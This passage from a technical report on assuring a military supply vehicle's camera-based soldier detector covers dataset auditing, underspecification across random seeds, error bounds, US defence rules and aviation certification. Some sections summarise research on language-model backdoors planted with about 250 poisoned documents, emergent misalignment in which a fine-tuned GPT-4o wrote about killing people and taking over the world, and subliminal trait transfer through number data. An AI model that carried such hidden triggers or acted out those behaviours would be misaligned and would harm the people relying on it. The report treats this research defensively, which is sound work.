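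Previous work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large datasets hard to poison. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage. They saw the same pattern in smaller experiments where the poisoning had a different effect, and when they added poisoned examples during fine-tuning. The attacks they studied don't change a model's behavior when the trigger is absent, so an ordinary test can miss them.

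All of these models process text, and the study does not show that 250 images would be enough to corrupt a detector like the supply vehicle's. But its consequence for sampling audits holds for any model where the harmful number stays roughly constant. If $k$ bad examples are hidden among $N$, an audit of $n$ random examples includes at least one of them with probability of about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^k.$$

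For $k = 250$, this reaches 95 per cent when the auditors examine about 1.2 per cent of the dataset, however large it is.

| Examples in the dataset | Chance that a sample of 3,000 includes one of the 250 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 1,200 |
| 1 million | 53% | 12,000 |
| 10 million | 7% | 120,000 |
| 100 million | 0.7% | 1.2 million |

If an attacker had to poison 0.1 per cent of the data, a random sample of 3,000 examples would have a 95 per cent chance of including a bad one, however large the dataset. The fixed-size audits that work for labels limit the error rate, but a large dataset can contain 250 malicious examples at a rate far too low to matter for ordinary mistakes.

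This is fairly good news for the supply vehicle, whose dataset is small enough to sample properly. But the calculation holds only if auditors recognise bad examples, and an altered image can look harmless to a person. Controlling who can add images is probably a better defence than spotting the bad ones afterwards. Provenance records also help investigators trace an attack. If they learn that an intruder used one contractor's account in March, the records show which images came from that account and which models were trained on them.

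### Weights trained on unknown data

Developers of many vision components download a network that somebody else trained on a large collection of photographs, then train it further on their own images. This is called fine-tuning, and it needs much less data than training from scratch. But the supply vehicle's provenance record would then begin with the download, and none of its dataset requirements would apply to what the network had already learned.

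A hash can confirm that the developers received the file the supplier published, but it can't show what went into it. Auditors can't sample a dataset they don't have. Fine-tuning on clean images may not remove a problem. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned language model on clean text, the attack weakened only slowly, and how much it weakened depended on how they had introduced the poison.

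The cleanest solution is to start from arbitrary weights, or from a network trained on data the program can inspect, even though this means collecting more images. If that is impractical, the program should record the gap openly and find other safeguards. For data that a program cannot assure, such as third-party data, the Club suggests adding safeguards to the surrounding software. On the supply vehicle, simple range checks would not detect a soldier the network had missed, so an independent sensor such as the bumper radar is a better safeguard.

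If the downloaded network had already trained on the verification images, the test would be too easy. The program can rule this out by collecting its verification images after the network's weights were published and keeping them private.

### What American defence rules require

American defence rules treat the integrity of training data mainly as a cybersecurity matter. In its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, DoD (2025) tells its organisations that they must protect the integrity and confidentiality of AI systems and of their input, training and output data. Although it uses the word "must", the department describes the guide as guidance and best practice, and cites binding policy only where it exists. Organisations may adapt the guide's measures, but they have to document departures from their security baseline so that the official who authorises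 the system can weigh the risk. The guide leaves performance expectations to other documents and does not cover whether a well-protected dataset includes, for example, any soldiers at night.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence act, required the Secretary of Defense to develop and implement a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days of 18 December 2025, or by mid-June 2026. The policy must cover threats including model tampering and supply chain attacks, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring that protect systems from corruption and unauthorised manipulation. The section doesn't name data poisoning, but these terms are broad enough to include it. A report on the department's current practices was due by 31 August 2026. As of early October, the department does not appear to have published the policy.

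The act's next section, 1513, is more explicit about data. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), it orders a security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires. The framework will cover data poisoning and tampering, and will apply to model weights and the data used to develop them. Contractors will have to comply once the Pentagon has written it into its procurement rules. The framework will concentrate on highly capable systems that attackers are most likely to target, so it is unclear how much it will require of a small detector on a supply vehicle.

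According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system they rely on. This requirement covers control of the finished system, so a program could meet it even if somebody had poisoned the training dataset years earlier.

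The newest rule, an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", comes closest to requiring a provenance record. It took effect on 8 September, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* quotes the instruction's requirement for "a record of models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". The record goes into the software's evidence package, much like a list of its components.

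The requirement appears among rules for developers who use AI to write or test code, so it is more naturally read as applying only to that use. It would then cover the coding assistant used to help write the braking logic, but not the images used to train the camera component to recognise soldiers. A lawyer might argue that the images are covered too, because MIL-STD-882E counts weights as software, which would make training a network a way of generating software.

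Other parts of the instruction could help the supply vehicle's program more. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* lists a risk assessment for third-party and open-source components, which considers how trustworthy the source is and how well it protects integrity. This assessment could sensibly be extended to downloaded weights. The instruction also calls for contracts to secure enough data rights to maintain and modify the software. For an ML component, those rights should cover the original images, the manifests, the training script and the seed, because the government can't retrain the network or check what went into it if the contractor delivers only the weights.

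## Why sound data does not settle how the model behaves

Suppose the supply vehicle's development team has traced its dataset requirements to the hazard, covered the operating conditions, audited the labels and signed the manifest. To use this evidence in place of code analysis, the team still has to argue that the model is right because the data is right. The equivalent step is fairly safe for conventional software, because source code determines what a program does, apart from compiler faults and differences in hardware. A network's behavior depends on its architecture, training procedure and random seed as well as its training data.

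A single neuron with two inputs is enough to show the problem. The first input is 1 if the image contains a soldier's outline, and the second is 1 if it contains a truck. The neuron outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the vehicle brakes if the output is 0.6 or more. Every training image shows either a soldier beside a truck, labelled 1, or an empty track, labelled 0. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this data perfectly. Because the two inputs are always equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. The difference between the weights therefore stays at its starting value, which the random seed determines.

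| Starting weights | Weights after training | Soldier beside a truck | Soldier alone | Truck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.0, brakes | 0.8, brakes | 0.2, carries on |
| 0 and 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.0, brakes | 0.2, carries on | 0.8, brakes |

Both networks get a perfect score on a test with more images of the same two kinds, but the second would hit a soldier standing alone. This problem is called underspecification, which means that several models can fit the same dataset and get the same test score yet behave differently in use.

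Adding images of soldiers without trucks solves the problem here, because only the weights 1 and 0 then fit the data. In a network with a million weights, however, nobody can list everything the data leaves undetermined. The National Academies (2025), in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, accept that data specifies an ML component and that this specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, roughly that an input between two training examples gets an answer between their labels. A soldier alone isn't between a soldier with a truck and an empty track, so even a perfectly smooth network could get it wrong.

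### Fifty networks that differ only in the seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) published the best-known measurements of underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on many more images, 30 times with different seeds and starting values for the new weights.

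All the networks then underwent two "stress tests", which check behaviour that an ordinary test leaves out. One used the ordinary test images, artificially damaged at the highest setting. The other, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
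|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Fifty copies of ResNet-50, trained identically on the same data, varied over 20 times as much in their scores on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on damaged ones. The copies had different defects, which an unsuitable dataset alone would not explain, because it should have given all 50 the same ones.

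For a safety engineer, the low averages matter more than the spread between seeds, because a classifier that gets 20 per cent of pixelated images right is useless whatever its seed. The choice of seed matters more where performance is close to acceptable, as in a medical case from the same study. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Performance varied more on these images than on the standard test, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the new camera's smaller sample (p = 0.007). Two copies whose confidence was about equally reliable on the four familiar cameras differed visibly in reliability on the fifth.

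### What later work has found

The seed matters much less when the test conditions match the training conditions. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained networks on small photographs 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After the longest training, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set, but nearly all of that difference was luck with particular images. When Jordan split the test set in two, the quarter of networks that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. He found exceptions where training was unstable and where the test conditions differed from those in training.

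This result counts in favour of data assurance. If a dataset covers a condition well, the seed should have little effect on the average error rate under that condition. The seed can still affect which images the network gets wrong. Of the 60,000 networks in one group, 36 per cent classified one image correctly and 61 per cent another. Two versions of the supply vehicle's component could therefore miss the same share of soldiers but different ones. One version might fail at the same sentry post every morning.

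Newer work confirms that unfamiliar conditions are an exception. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recogniser six times from the same starting weights, using different random seeds. The seed affected little more than the order of the recordings and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. The six word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out recordings from the same source, but spread over 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The version that scored best on the familiar source scored worst on Common Voice.

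More data reduced the effect of the random seed only in some cases. Ginjala and colleagues compared the seed's effect with that of a major design choice, using 30 measures of how unequally the system treated groups of speakers. The seed had the larger effect on 23 measures with 460 hours of clean recordings, but on only 6 with 960 hours of more varied recordings. However, increasing the clean recordings from 100 to 460 hours made the differences between seeds larger. Variety probably matters more than volume, although the experiment designed to separate their effects was inconclusive.

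Seed differences also complicate experiments on datasets. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that seed differences increase the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another. Similarly, if the supply vehicle's engineers remove half of the twilight approaches and retrain the network to see what happens, they need several training runs on each dataset. With only one run on each, they cannot tell the effect of the missing images from that of a new seed.

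### A measured shortcut

Even when every label in a dataset is correct, a network can learn a shortcut, meaning that it relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't part of the task. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

D'Amour and colleagues measured how much the strength of one shortcut varies. They trained the language model BERT five times from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models did about equally well at the task, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's.

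To measure the shortcut, the researchers compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". A model that ignores gender should score the profession sentence as equally similar to the other two. For each model, they calculated the difference between the two similarity scores for many professions and correlated it with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was about 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. A model's accuracy at the main task barely predicted the strength of its shortcut.

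All the models had the shortcut to some degree, so an auditor who found the same association in the training text could have predicted it, but not how strong it would be in the model the developers chose to release. The same is true of the supply vehicle and its trucks. To find out how much the network depends on the trucks, testers have to erase them from the images and count how many soldiers the network still detects.

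### What the examples can guarantee

Statistics can put a limit on a network's error rate, but the limit depends heavily on whether the examples also helped to choose the network. Suppose training could have produced any of $M$ networks, and that $n$ independent examples come from the conditions of use. A standard bound states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of the $M$ networks satisfies

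$$\text{error in use} \le \text{error on the examples} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A network with one million 16-bit weights has 16 million bits, so $M = 2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ and $\ln M$ is about 11.1 million. With 100,000 training examples, the margin is about 7.4. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless. Reducing the margin to 1 would take 5.5 million examples, and reducing it to one percentage point would take about 55 billion.

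Held-out data works much better because the developers finish the network before anyone tests it on those examples. That leaves only one candidate, so $\ln M$ is zero.

| Examples | Candidates | Number of examples | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every possible network | 100,000 | 740 percentage points |
| Held-out data | One finished network | 10,000 | 1.2 percentage points |
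| Held-out data | The best of 20 finished networks | 10,000 | 1.7 percentage points |

If the network makes no errors on 10,000 held-out examples, the calculation used for the 3,000 approaches gives a much lower limit, about 0.03 per cent.

The margin for held-out data is valid only if testers draw the examples from the conditions of use. Suppose a network gets 10 per cent of night images wrong and 0.5 per cent of the rest. If night images make up 5 per cent of the test, the network's test error rate is about 1 per cent, and adding the margin gives an upper limit of 2.2 per cent. But the vehicle's operating plan puts 25 per cent of the driving at night, so the real error rate would be 2.9 per cent, which exceeds the limit even though the formula is correct.

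Researchers have found tighter bounds for training data. One approach compresses the trained network. If developers can describe it in $b$ bits, using a scheme they fixed before training, then $b \ln 2$ replaces $\ln M$. For a margin of 10 percentage points with 100,000 examples, they would have to fit the million weights into about 2,900 bits, and even a 50-point margin allows only about 9 kilobytes. Another approach, PAC-Bayes, averages over many sets of weights and measures how far training moved them from a distribution chosen in advance. These methods can give meaningful limits for some networks, but usually looser ones than a test on held-out data. They still assume the examples match the conditions of use. They also need measurements of the trained network, so they don't provide a guarantee from the data alone.

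### Two findings on language models

Findings from 2025 made the connection between a dataset and a model's behaviour look weaker still. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and the model then produced harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including text about killing people and taking over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the dataset presented as educational. A check of the code alone would therefore miss how the dataset presents it, which also affected the model's behaviour.

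Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models for it. Only two showed the effect with both seeds tested, and each had over 200 billion weights. Three others showed it with only one seed. The length of training also mattered. After eight of 40 training steps, one of the largest models had learned at least 93 per cent of the coding task, with no sign of wider misconduct. The misconduct appeared only with further training on the same dataset.

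Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, and its cause as contested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is brittle. In that study, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model, but the improvement came largely from the length of the responses in the data. Brittleness would not make a data reviewer's job easier, because few dataset requirements would limit response length.

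The second finding, by Cloud and colleagues, is called subliminal learning. In one example, a "teacher" model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers. The researchers discard anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it answers "owl" more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

This effect also depends on the training settings. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* using LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. In one experiment, wolves appeared in 9 per cent of the student's answers before training, about 1 per cent after training with a very small addition, and 50 per cent after training with a larger one. The effect weakened or disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from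 those in training. It also disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable way for traits to spread.

That conclusion may not extend to small image classifiers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect in a digit classifier when all its weights are trained, and reports that the mechanism it identifies in language models does not explain this case. Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran the experiment closest to a perception model in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They trained a small teacher network to recognise handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three meaningless spare outputs. A student with the same starting weights then learned to copy only the spare outputs, on images of random noise. Without any training on digits,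 it recognised an average of 55 per cent of them, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Across 100 runs with different seeds, the result ranged from 26 to 76 per cent.

Emergent misalignment has little direct relevance to the supply vehicle. Its component returns boxes and scores, so it has no general behaviour to corrupt, and it is far smaller than the open models that consistently showed the effect. Subliminal learning is more relevant, but only if another network (the teacher) helps to produce the training data and starts from the same base model as the component (the student). *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on numbers alone can change how a model represents images. In 53 of 56 students, the representations of unrelated pictures moved towards the teacher's topic, such as cats or the colour crimson. The average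 shift for animals and colours was modest, about 5 per cent of the distance between pictures of the topic and other pictures.

The supply vehicle's program could meet that condition by accident. Suppose the developers fine-tune a downloaded network, use it to score new images, and then use those scores to train a replacement that starts from the same download. A weakness in the first network might pass to the second even if auditors found nothing wrong with the images or boxes. None of these experiments used an object detector, so the hazard is not established, but it is a reason for caution. The program can reduce the risk by having people draw the boxes, or by using a labelling network with different starting weights. Its provenance record should show which method it used.

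### Data evidence as support for testing

Advocates of data assurance can accept all these results, because neither Banks and Ashmore nor AMLAS claimed that sound data alone is enough. On this view, data evidence was always meant to support model testing, not replace it.

This is a good reply, and the statistics strengthen it. The 1.2-point margin depends on the test data matching the conditions of use, and only evidence about the data can show that it does. Ginjala and colleagues' results also suggest that a more varied dataset can make a model's behavior depend less on the random seed. But anyone who makes this reply gives up the stronger claim that a program with good data evidence can skip the tests and treat code analysis as done.

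Testing adds evidence about the particular weights that will go on the vehicle. It doesn't matter that another seed would have given a different network, provided the developers test the exact file they install. If they retrain, even on the same data, they have a new network and must repeat the tests. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test that measure more than the average score.

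| Type of test | What testers do | Example for the supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Score each group in the test data separately | Count missed soldiers among those lying down at night |
| Shifted | Change the test conditions in a known way | Use a scratched lens or an unfamiliar uniform |
| Contrastive | Change one thing in an example and compare the outputs | Erase the truck and check that the soldier's box remains |

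Engineers can also train five or ten networks with different seeds and run the same stress tests on all of them. If the networks disagree widely in dust, for instance, the training data probably doesn't determine how they behave there, and the engineers know to collect more data in dust. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data does determine behaviour, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

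Within a narrow range of inputs, formal verification goes further than testing because it proves something about every input. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small digit classifiers that differed only in their seeds. For each of 100 images, a verification program tried to prove that changing each pixel by up to 0.007 could not alter the classifier's answer. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points across the classifiers. The program found proofs for an average of 54 per cent of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Some images without a proof may have been safe, because the program had only five minutes for each.

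Le and Cao advise against choosing the seed with the most proofs. They are right when researchers want to compare training methods, but the objection matters less for a program that will install only one network, because each proof holds for that network however its developers chose it. It is harder to know what the proofs imply for other images. When the researchers split the 100 digit images in two, classifiers that did well on one half nearly always did well on the other. With images of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31. The proofs also cover only tiny changes to particular images, which is far less than proving that a network detects soldiers in fog. The National Academies note that such methods don't scale to large networks.

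### Monitors and a second sensor

Testing ends before the vehicle enters service, but a runtime monitor keeps checking while the vehicle drives. One kind checks whether the vehicle is within its operating conditions. The supply vehicle's visibility instrument does this, and it is fairly trustworthy because it doesn't use the camera network. According to the National Academies, a monitor that relies on machine learning will make its own errors, which could threaten safety.

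Another kind, a novelty detector, looks for unfamiliar inputs inside the stated conditions. It compares the network's internal representation of a new image with those of known images. It can miss unfamiliar inputs because networks learn to represent only what the training task requires. If the camera network never had to tell a poncho from a tarpaulin, it may represent them the same way, and the detector will raise no alarm when a soldier in a poncho steps onto the track.

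Engineers can test a novelty detector by leaving all the snow images out of training and checking whether it flags them. The detection rate applies to unforeseen conditions only if they resemble snow in the relevant respects, which nobody can check before the vehicle enters service.

Even an imperfect monitor is useful if the vehicle responds sensibly to a doubtful image. The National Academies recommend slowing down and gathering more information. Slowing from 8 to 4 metres per second would cut the supply vehicle's stopping distance from 14.7 metres to 4.7. With the same margin of about 5 metres, the slower vehicle can stop safely even if the network first detects a soldier 10 metres away, where the soldier fills more of the image. But the vehicle won't slow down if the network wrongly classifies the track as empty with high confidence and the monitor doesn't flag the image.

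Redundancy can help in that case, provided the second system fails at different times from the first. If the camera component and a bumper radar each miss one soldier in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one soldier in a million. The second system cannot simply be the same network trained with a new seed. In the ImageNet experiment, each ResNet-50 copy was wrong on 24.1 per cent of ordinary images, and two copies gave different answers on 16 per cent. Whenever only one copy is wrong, the two must disagree, so this happened on at most 16 per cent of images. Both were therefore wrong on at least

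$$24.1 - \frac{16.0}{2} = 16.1 \text{ per cent}$$

of images. Independent errors would have coincided on only 5.8 per cent. When one copy was wrong, the other was wrong too at least two times in three.

A radar is more likely to fail independently of the camera because dust and darkness affect it much less. Both may still fail in the camera's worst case, since a soldier lying in a rut could be hard to see and below the radar beam. The program should therefore stage approaches to prone soldiers and count how often both systems miss at the same time, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

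## Data evidence in aviation certification

Civil aviation regulators have gone further than anyone else in specifying what should replace code-level evidence for an ML component. Their starting point resembles Banks and Ashmore's. In 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote that assurance should "intuitively" shift to the correctness, completeness and representativeness of the data, and to the learning process and its verification (Aviation Today, 2021). EASA never proposed relying on the data alone, since it said in the same passage that the main challenge was to guarantee that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on operational data it has never seen.

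### Learning assurance

EASA calls the replacement learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) quotes the definition from the agency's March 2024 concept paper. Learning assurance consists of planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. As a result, the component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough and be robust. Good data may help with all of this, but somebody has to measure performance and robustness on the trained component.

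The concept papers turn the definition into numbered objectives. The following objectives are most relevant to choosing between data evidence and other evidence.

| Objective | What the developers must do | Subject of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define data quality requirements, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and verify the data against them | Data |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Define performance measures and check the model on independent data that reflects operating conditions | Model |
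| LM-03 | Identify the training software and hardware, and qualify them if the safety argument relies on them | Training |
| LM-04 | Give quantified limits on how far performance may fall on new data | Model |
| LM-06 | Document any change between the trained model and the installed one, and show that it does no harm | Installed model |

The supply vehicle's eight dataset requirements would be the right kind of document for the two data objectives. However, the objectives don't establish whether 100 approaches per combination of light and visibility is enough. The developers would probably have to justify that figure by expert judgement, as they do under AMLAS.

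The newest text is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, on which EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations where the human is remote or absent. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) summarised what AI assurance now includes. Developers must control how they collect, select and label data, and manage its quality and representativeness. Besides these data controls, they must carry out robustness tests, verification and validation, configuration control and monitoring in service.

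*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), an unofficial guide to the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes how EASA handles the missing link between requirements and weights. EASA treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. Nobody can show which rule produced an output, so the developers show that the component produced it inside the conditions they designed it for. This link is much weaker, because a component can fail inside those conditions. If the supply vehicle's camera misses a soldier standing on dry gravel at noon, the input was well inside the operating conditions, and the proxy doesn't help explain the failure.

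None of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as its response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal in 2026 is to apply that framework to particular areas of aviation.

EASA also limits which ML applications it will consider. Aviation grades systems by design assurance level (DAL), from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting only applications with no ML component at Level A or B. A component whose failure could kill someone generally belongs at one of those two levels, so the supply vehicle's camera would fall outside the European guidance for the same reason that it falls under SwCI 1 in MIL-STD-882E.

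### The joint standard is still a draft

Meeting EASA's objectives requires an agreed method, which a joint committee of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE International, its American partner, has been writing since 2019. EUROCAE will publish the standard as ED-324 and SAE will publish it as ARP6983. As of early October 2026, they have not published it. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

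That target has already slipped. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides, the first American ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so even if the committee meets the new date, the document's first users will go six months without the examples.

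The slides and Bezzecchi and colleagues both describe drafts, and the details may change. In the data management process, developers set quality criteria, decide how to collect and prepare the data, and divide it into training, validation and test sets. Verification then compares the datasets, the descriptions of data processing and the trained model with their requirements. (The draft also has a process called "ML validation", which checks the requirements and has nothing to do with the validation set.)

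After that, the conventional standards apply. Developers must show that the model keeps its performance when they fit it to the real system, and DO-178C still governs the software that runs it. ED-324 therefore adds requirements for data and learning without replacing the code checks. Its first edition will cover only supervised learning (training on labelled examples) that is completed before the system enters service, and only up to Level C.

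### The American objection

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes part in the committee, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the system that flies. In meetings with industry, the FAA listed six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence.

| Characteristic | What it means |
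|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the model's outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operating conditions, and outside them |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model is in use |
| Confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly |
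| Data completeness | Whether the data covers the range of valid inputs |

Only the last of these is a property of the data. The experiments on underspecification support the FAA's position, because only a test of the installed network shows which of the possible networks the developers got. The European approach also has a strength, since data management is needed to show that the test data resembles the conditions of use. The two positions overlap, because EASA's objectives also include tests of the model. They differ mostly over which evidence is primary and which is supporting.

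The FAA has accepted a method of compliance for a small neural network that would recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, applied at Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. As evidence, Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and how engineers had collected it, and the results of tests against the requirements. The FAA did not relax its normal rules for the network.

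This is a success for data evidence, but the case was easy. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that takes too much computing, so engineers can presumably run the old algorithm to get the right answer for any input. ACAS Xu's table similarly provides reference answers, but a network that processes camera images has no comparable source.

### Requirements for pictures of runway signs

In 2023, Dmitriev and colleagues took a runway sign classifier through the objectives for Level C. This is the study mentioned earlier for treating datasets as high-level requirements. A forward-facing camera on a taxiing aircraft photographs the signs beside the taxiway, and a network finds each sign and identifies its type. The team's earlier version, built at Level D, only informed the pilot. The new version could trigger a cockpit warning or brake automatically, for example if the aircraft were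 about to pass a holding-position sign without permission.

The team turned the operating conditions into explicit dataset requirements.

| Condition | Values the dataset must contain | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | San Francisco, Boston, San Diego | 3 |
| Weather | Fair, rain, snow, fog | 4 |
| Time of day | Dawn, morning, afternoon, dusk | 4 |
| Distance | 10–12, 12–14 and 14–16 m | 3 |
| Height of the camera | 1.0–1.3, 1.3–1.6 and 1.6–1.9 m | 3 |
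| Sideways offset from the sign | 0–0.7, 0.7–1.4 and 1.4–2 m | 3 |

These requirements are far better than "representative of all weather conditions", because a reviewer can check each image against them. But they set no minimum number of images. Four well-chosen images, each showing a different kind of weather and a different time of day, could include all 20 values and satisfy the list.

Night conditions are missing, although aircraft taxi at night. The distances are also hard to connect to the hazard because the published requirements give no stopping distance, which a reviewer following the chain back from the dataset would want. An aircraft that taxied at 8 metres per second and braked like the supply vehicle would need 14.7 metres to stop, so first detecting a sign at 12 metres would be too late.

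### Tagging the files

To connect the images to the requirements, the team wrote a tool called DataTrace. The procedure has four steps:

1. Engineers write each dataset requirement in a requirements management system, where it has an identifier.
2. While preparing the data, staff tag each file with the conditions it represents, such as RAIN or DUSK.
3. DataTrace fetches the requirements and stores links in both directions between them and the tagged files.
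4. It produces a traceability matrix, which lists the files under each requirement, and a chart showing how many there are.

The reviewers used the matrix to pick sample images and check that they complied. This check is important because DataTrace counts tags but cannot verify that an image tagged RAIN shows rain.

The team used Git, the usual tool for source code, for version control, along with an extension called DVC. Git handles large image files badly, so DVC keeps the images on a separate server and stores a small text file in Git that refers to them. Each of the two networks had its own repository, which made it harder for images from one dataset to leak into the other.

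The published matrix holds 552 items. It doesn't identify which of the two datasets they come from, but anyone can check its sums.

| Condition | Items listed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Fair 228, rain 108, fog 96, snow 48 | 480 |
| Time of day | Dawn 180, morning 156, dusk 144, afternoon 72 | 552 |
| Airport | Boston 218, San Diego 48, no row for San Francisco | 266 |
| Distance | One row for all items | 552 |
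| Height | One row for all items | 552 |

The time-of-day counts add up to the total, but the weather counts do not. At least 72 items, or 13 per cent, have none of the four weather tags. The staff may have forgotten to tag them, or they may show weather that the requirements don't list. San Francisco would need 286 items for the airport counts to reach the total. The paper explains neither gap. To its credit, the method lets an outsider find both with simple arithmetic, but somebody on the project should have found them first.

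The six conditions give 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations. Each image shows only one, so 552 images can cover at most 43 per cent of them, leaving at least 744 with no image. Two facts make this gap less serious. Snow is so rare at San Diego and San Francisco that a program could reasonably exclude it there, which removes 216 combinations and raises the maximum coverage to 51 per cent. There are also only 166 pairs of values from different conditions, which 552 images could easily cover many times over.

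The matrix counts images for one condition at a time, so it doesn't show which conditions occur together. All 48 snow images could show Boston at dawn and the totals would be the same. The matrix also has only one row each for distance and height, so it doesn't show how the images divide among the three bands. DataTrace already holds the tags, so listing the missing pairs of conditions would take very little extra work.

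### Two networks and a monitor

Level C includes objectives that the team could not meet for a single network, so it built two and compared them.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them |
| Layers in the image-processing part | 19 | 50 |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
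| Images | Rendered by the FlightGear flight simulator | Rendered by the X-Plane flight simulator |

Different people developed the two. The requirements also call for different electronic hardware, which the study does not demonstrate because it tested only the models.

A monitor compares the outputs. If the networks name the same type of sign and their boxes overlap enough, it passes on the first network's answer. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU):

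$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside either box}}.$$

The team set the IoU threshold at 0.32. Two boxes of the same size, one shifted sideways by half its width, have an IoU of 0.33 and would pass.

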